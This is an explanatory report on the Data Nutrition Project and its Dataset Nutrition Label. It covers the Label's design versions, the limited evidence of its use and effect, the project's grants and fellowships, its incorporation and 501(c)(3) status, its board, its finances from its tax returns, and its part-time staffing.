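Yellow marks could confuse people who read both generations of the Label. In 2020, a yellow mark meant that a remedy existed. In the newer Label, yellow means risky, green means safe and gray means unknown.

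More than 13,000 people entered a 2024 competition to build models with SLICE-3D. The article about its Label came out the following year, so the Label is mostly useful to people who reuse the images. Li and colleagues acknowledge that making a Label takes a lot of work and that different people might answer the questions differently. They report efforts to automate more of the process and to add charts of the data, which would restore part of the 2018 design.

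### Evidence of use and effect

The project has also labeled LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images that developers have used to train large AI models. The 2018 prototype could not have done this because it only handled tables of up to 10,000 rows, but people can answer a list of questions about a dataset of any size. The Data Nutrition Project's website reports work with the United Nations on quality measures for humanitarian data, a collaboration with Microsoft Research, and a 2022 award from Prix Ars Electronica for the second generation of the Label. These show that institutions were interested, but not how many practitioners read a Label before choosing data. Etulain and colleagues looked for evidence that people were using the Initiative's products, but they found little information overall and give no usage figures for the Label.

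There is even less evidence about the Label's effect. In November 2025, Li and colleagues, two of whom belong to the project, wrote that its direct impact on dataset choice and model performance "remains underexplored." *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) is the most useful independent assessment. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 documentation frameworks and 22 papers with evidence about how they work. They classified both the 2018 and 2020 Label papers as feasibility analyses, meaning that the teams had shown they could make a Label but had not tested it with practitioners. The 2020 team had asked for feedback, but Winecoff and Bogen did not count consultations that a paper mentioned only briefly.

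In one study of another kind of dataset documentation, which Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, practitioners who had the documentation were more likely to raise ethical concerns without a prompt. Those without it often recognized similar concerns once the researcher asked. Both groups had trouble making concrete plans to address them. The 2020 Label's alerts suggest remedies where they exist, which might help with planning, but someone would have to test this.

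Winecoff and Bogen also found that people often write documentation in a hurry, because employers seldom reward it. These writers copy text from documents about other systems or leave questions blank. A Label with 60 questions could easily have the same problems unless experts check it, as they did for SLICE-3D.

Researchers have since put more effort into dataset descriptions that software can read. *CroissantMiner* (2026), which presents a way to extract and check such descriptions automatically, lists the Label among the early documentation frameworks. It also cites large-scale analyses that found persistent gaps in dataset documentation.

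## Turning a fellowship project into a nonprofit

When the Assembly program ended in spring 2018, the Data Nutrition Project had a paper and a prototype but was not yet a legal entity. It took more than four years to become a recognized charity. In that time the team redesigned the Label and, according to the project's website, presented the new version in 2020 at a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

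### The $230,000 grant

The largest known grant from these years came from the Initiative, the fund behind Assembly. Etulain and colleagues list it as $230,000 but don't give its date or terms. All but one of the Initiative's grants are known to date from 2017 to 2019, and the timeline of the other is unknown. The project started in 2018, so unless this grant is the exception, the team received it in 2018 or 2019.

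The grant was probably a "network grant." The Initiative's director and the two anchor institutions found recipients for these grants through their own contacts, so that they could fund promising work quickly. The 29 network grants averaged about $250,000. The seven awards from the Initiative's only open competition, which was for projects on AI and the news, averaged about $100,000.

The grant was just under 1 percent of the $23,325,884 that the Initiative gave out, but it was large for an Assembly project. The Initiative gave the Assembly Accelerator $60,000 in total for small follow-up grants to teams from the program, and the Data Nutrition Project alone received almost four times that amount.

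Most of this money does not appear in the later nonprofit's accounts. The nonprofit's 2022 tax return, republished in Siviq's *Data Nutrition Project Inc*, shows no income from 2018 to 2020, then $40,000 in 2021 and $61,150 in 2022, the Initiative's last year. Even if all of that income came from the Initiative, almost $129,000 of the grant must have gone elsewhere, assuming the Initiative paid it in full. A university or another charity may have held the money for the team, as is common for projects without their own charitable status.

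### Consumer Reports and the return to Assembly

Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, also supported the project through a fellowship for Chmielinski. Consumer Reports (2020) named Chmielinski a 2020–2021 Digital Lab fellow in September 2020, to do research and build materials for the Label. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation supported the fellowship program. An undated Consumer Reports biography of Chmielinski instead puts the fellowship in 2022.

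The fellowship almost certainly began in the fall of 2020. Chmielinski's article about the project appeared on the Consumer Reports site on May 17, 2021, and the fellows presented their work at an event that month. In October, Consumer Reports (2021) announced the next group of fellows, who worked on connected devices, online ads and digital financial services. The 2022 date may be a mistake, or Consumer Reports may have renewed its support while the team was working on the third version of the Label.

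Consumer Reports' undated call for applicants, *Calling all public interest tech researchers!*, describes a ten-month paid fellowship that doesn't require moving. Fellows can use the organization's laboratories and work with its reporters and advocates. If Chmielinski had similar terms, the stipend paid for the project leader's time and added nothing to a shared budget.

In January 2021, partway through that fellowship, the team returned to Assembly. For the program's fifth year, the Berkman Klein Center invited back five teams to develop their projects further. The teams met online, and each had an adviser. The Data Nutrition Project's adviser was Mary Gray, a professor at Indiana University who also worked at Microsoft Research. Sarah Newman was both a fellow on the team and one of the three people who designed and organized the Assembly fellowship. The teams presented their work at a public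 Berkman Klein Center showcase on May 17, the day Chmielinski's article came out.

The Harvard Data Science Initiative, a university research program, was another early supporter. Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts organization, listed it among the project's previous supporters in the credits published with its 2022 award to the project, but didn't give the amount or date of the support.

### Incorporation and charitable status

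Accounts of the project often merge the dates when the work started, when a company was created and when the government recognized that company as a charity.

| Date | Event | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2018 | The Assembly team started the project | Members could work together, but the project could not hold money or sign contracts in its own name |
| 2019 | Data Nutrition Project Inc formed in New Jersey | The corporation could open a bank account, sign contracts and take on debts separately from its members |
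| August 2022 | The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognized it as a 501(c)(3) | Donors could deduct their gifts, and the organization paid no federal income tax on its charitable income |

The organization's 2024 tax return, available on Siviq, gives 2019 as the year it formed and New Jersey as its legal home. But the 2022 return includes $1,100 in "incorporation fees," three years after the reported formation. The organization may have repaid someone late or used the label for other legal paperwork. A New Jersey state record would show the exact date.

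The evidence for 2022 is stronger. A copy of IRS data in 501c3lookup's *DATA NUTRITION PROJECT INC* gives August 2022 as the ruling date. That fits the organization's first tax return, which Josh Joseph signed as treasurer on May 30, 2022. The return, which Siviq also reproduces, is marked to show that the application for exemption was still pending.

Some charity listings use the ruling date as the organization's founding date. Cause IQ, a commercial database of nonprofits, gives 2022 as the "year formed," though by then the project was four years old and the corporation about three.

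The delay had practical consequences. A corporation can accept money before the IRS recognizes it as a charity, but donors can't be sure their gifts are deductible, and private foundations usually have to supervise a grant more closely. In its first return, the organization explained that it "did not operate to its potential" in 2021 because it had only recently applied for recognition. It received $40,000 that year and spent $2,100.

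Charitable status also brings restrictions. A 501(c)(3) may not pay out profits to insiders or campaign for political candidates, and the law limits how much it can lobby. It must make its annual returns public.

### The first board

The first return lists three officers: Mary Gray as president, Jessica Fjeld as secretary and Josh Joseph as treasurer. Fjeld was a lawyer at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, which advises clients on technology law. All three held the same posts in 2024, and none was paid.

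The Ars Electronica credits list a fourth director, James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard. Mickens does not appear in the tax returns for 2021, 2022 or 2024, and the 2024 return lists only three voting members. Filers must list every director, paid or unpaid. Either the organization left Mickens out of its 2022 return, or Mickens advised the board without formally belonging to it.

Gray, Mickens and Joseph had all been on Assembly's advisory board in 2018, so Gray and Mickens may well have known about the Label from the start. Gray then advised the team during the 2021 fellowship. The organization therefore had directors who understood its work, but its board came largely from one circle around Harvard and MIT.

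The three officers each reported spending five hours a week on the organization in 2021, ten in 2022 and two in 2024. These are probably rough estimates, since the officers' figures were identical each time. Chmielinski ran the organization without a seat on the board. The 2024 return lists Chmielinski as principal officer and as the person who keeps the books.

### Income and spending

The organization's income has grown every year since its first return, though it remains small.

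| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $40,000 | $2,100 | $37,900 | $37,900 |
| 2022 | $61,150 | $80,744 | −$19,594 | $20,406 |
| 2023 | $134,500 | $50,901 | $83,599 | $104,005 |
| 2024 | $206,934 | $213,384 | −$6,450 | $99,509 |

The accounts have small inconsistencies. The 2022 return starts with $2,100 more in net assets than the 2021 return ended with. The organization reported spending exactly that amount in 2021, so whoever prepared the 2022 return seems to have overlooked that expense.

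The large surplus in 2023 may partly reflect timing, because the organization records money when it is received or paid out, and a grant for two years of work can appear entirely in the first. The organization did not use up the surplus in 2024, however. Its assets at the end of that year would have covered five to six months of spending at the 2024 rate.

Two awards from 2023 may explain some of the growth. The Mozilla Foundation paid for a closed meeting of experts on AI auditing. The Burroughs Wellcome Fund, which supports biomedical research, funded an audit framework for medical AI, a joint project with Veronica Rotemberg, a dermatologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The Data Nutrition Project does not give the amounts, and the public versions of tax returns leave out donors' names. Some of the Burroughs Wellcome money may have gone to the hospital.

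The project has also tried to earn money. In 2024, its website offered to label companies' private datasets and advertised consulting and workshops. But it reported no income from services in 2023 or 2024. Almost all of its 2024 revenue, $206,671, came from contributions, and the remaining $263 was investment income. Unless it recorded customers' payments as contributions, it still depended almost entirely on donors.

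Independent contractors received $75,241 in 2022, or 93 percent of spending, and about the same share in 2024. The organization had no employees in 2024. According to that year's return on Siviq, it had looked at what similar nonprofits paid their executive directors, found that it could not afford a full-time one, and set an hourly rate instead.

The 2024 return also has some of the few published figures on use of the Label. The Label Maker attracted more than 100 new users that year, who submitted over 120 Labels. Many of those came from university students learning about data quality, so the figures are little evidence of whether professionals check a Label before they train a model. The organization also helped make three videos for data scientists and wrote a course on AI for city employees.

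### Who stayed and who joined

Only two of the five founders, Chmielinski and Newman, stayed on the team. Chmielinski led the project and Newman led its research. Joseph gave up the research work but kept his board seat.

Later members included Matt Taylor, the technical lead in 2022; Kemi Thomas, a software engineer who had worked in journalism; and Jessica Yurkofsky, a designer and librarian at metaLAB. By 2022 the project had added another engineer, a designer and a data science adviser. It had also expanded into a podcast and a children's book about the risks of algorithms, with its own illustrator.

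Etulain and colleagues describe the team as still part-time in 2022, based on an interview with Chmielinski in November 2021. Members' other jobs are consistent with this. Chris Kranzinger, the data science adviser, worked at Uber. An undated Shorenstein Center profile lists four positions for Chmielinski besides the project: a fellowship at the center (part of the Harvard Kennedy School), a research position at the Partnership on AI, an advisory role at the United Nations, and an affiliation with the Berkman Klein Center.

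### What the part-time structure gained and cost

Because it had no payroll, the organization could get through a year like 2021, when it spent almost nothing, without laying anyone off. Administration cost $3,290 in 2024, or 1.5 percent of spending, although this leaves out the value of the officers' unpaid time.

Outside jobs also seem to have brought in partners, and a small nonprofit with full-time staff might have struggled to make so many connections. Chmielinski's advisory role at the UN, for example, may have helped lead to the project's 2023 work on humanitarian data. In 2024 the project's members contributed to a Harvard Kennedy School report on AI documentation. Chmielinski also held a fellowship at Stanford in 2023–2024 to build Labels for common datasets on race and ethnicity.

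The main drawback was slow progress. The corporation existed for about three years before it had charitable status, and the third version of the Label came out four years after the first. Other groups with money from the Initiative moved faster. The founders of Tattle, an Indian fact-checking technology group, told the evaluators that they quit their full-time jobs after receiving a $100,000 grant. That was less than half of what the Data Nutrition Project got, though salaries in India are also lower. The Markup, an investigative news outlet, started with $750,000 from the Initiative and had raised $25 million by the end of its grant period.

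The project also depends heavily on Chmielinski, who is the principal officer and keeps the books. Several of the fellowships that supported the work were personal appointments, so if Chmielinski left, the organization could also lose part of its funding.

The Data Nutrition Project could have avoided running its own board and filing tax returns by joining an existing organization. Clean Insights, a 2017 Assembly project that measures how people use software without spying on them, joined Guardian Project, a software collective that already had grants. Independence gave the Data Nutrition Project control over the Label's standards, which matters because it certifies other people's data and may have to criticize a partner's dataset.

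### The organization in 2025 and 2026

The Data Nutrition Project was still operating in 2025. The Civic Tech Guide, a directory of public interest technology projects, marked it as active in an entry last changed on April 11, 2025. The article on the skin lesion Label came out that November.

The 2024 tax return is still the best guide to the nonprofit's leadership. It shows Chmielinski in charge and Gray, Fjeld and Joseph on the board. There is no sign that this had changed by 2026, but the evidence for that year is indirect.
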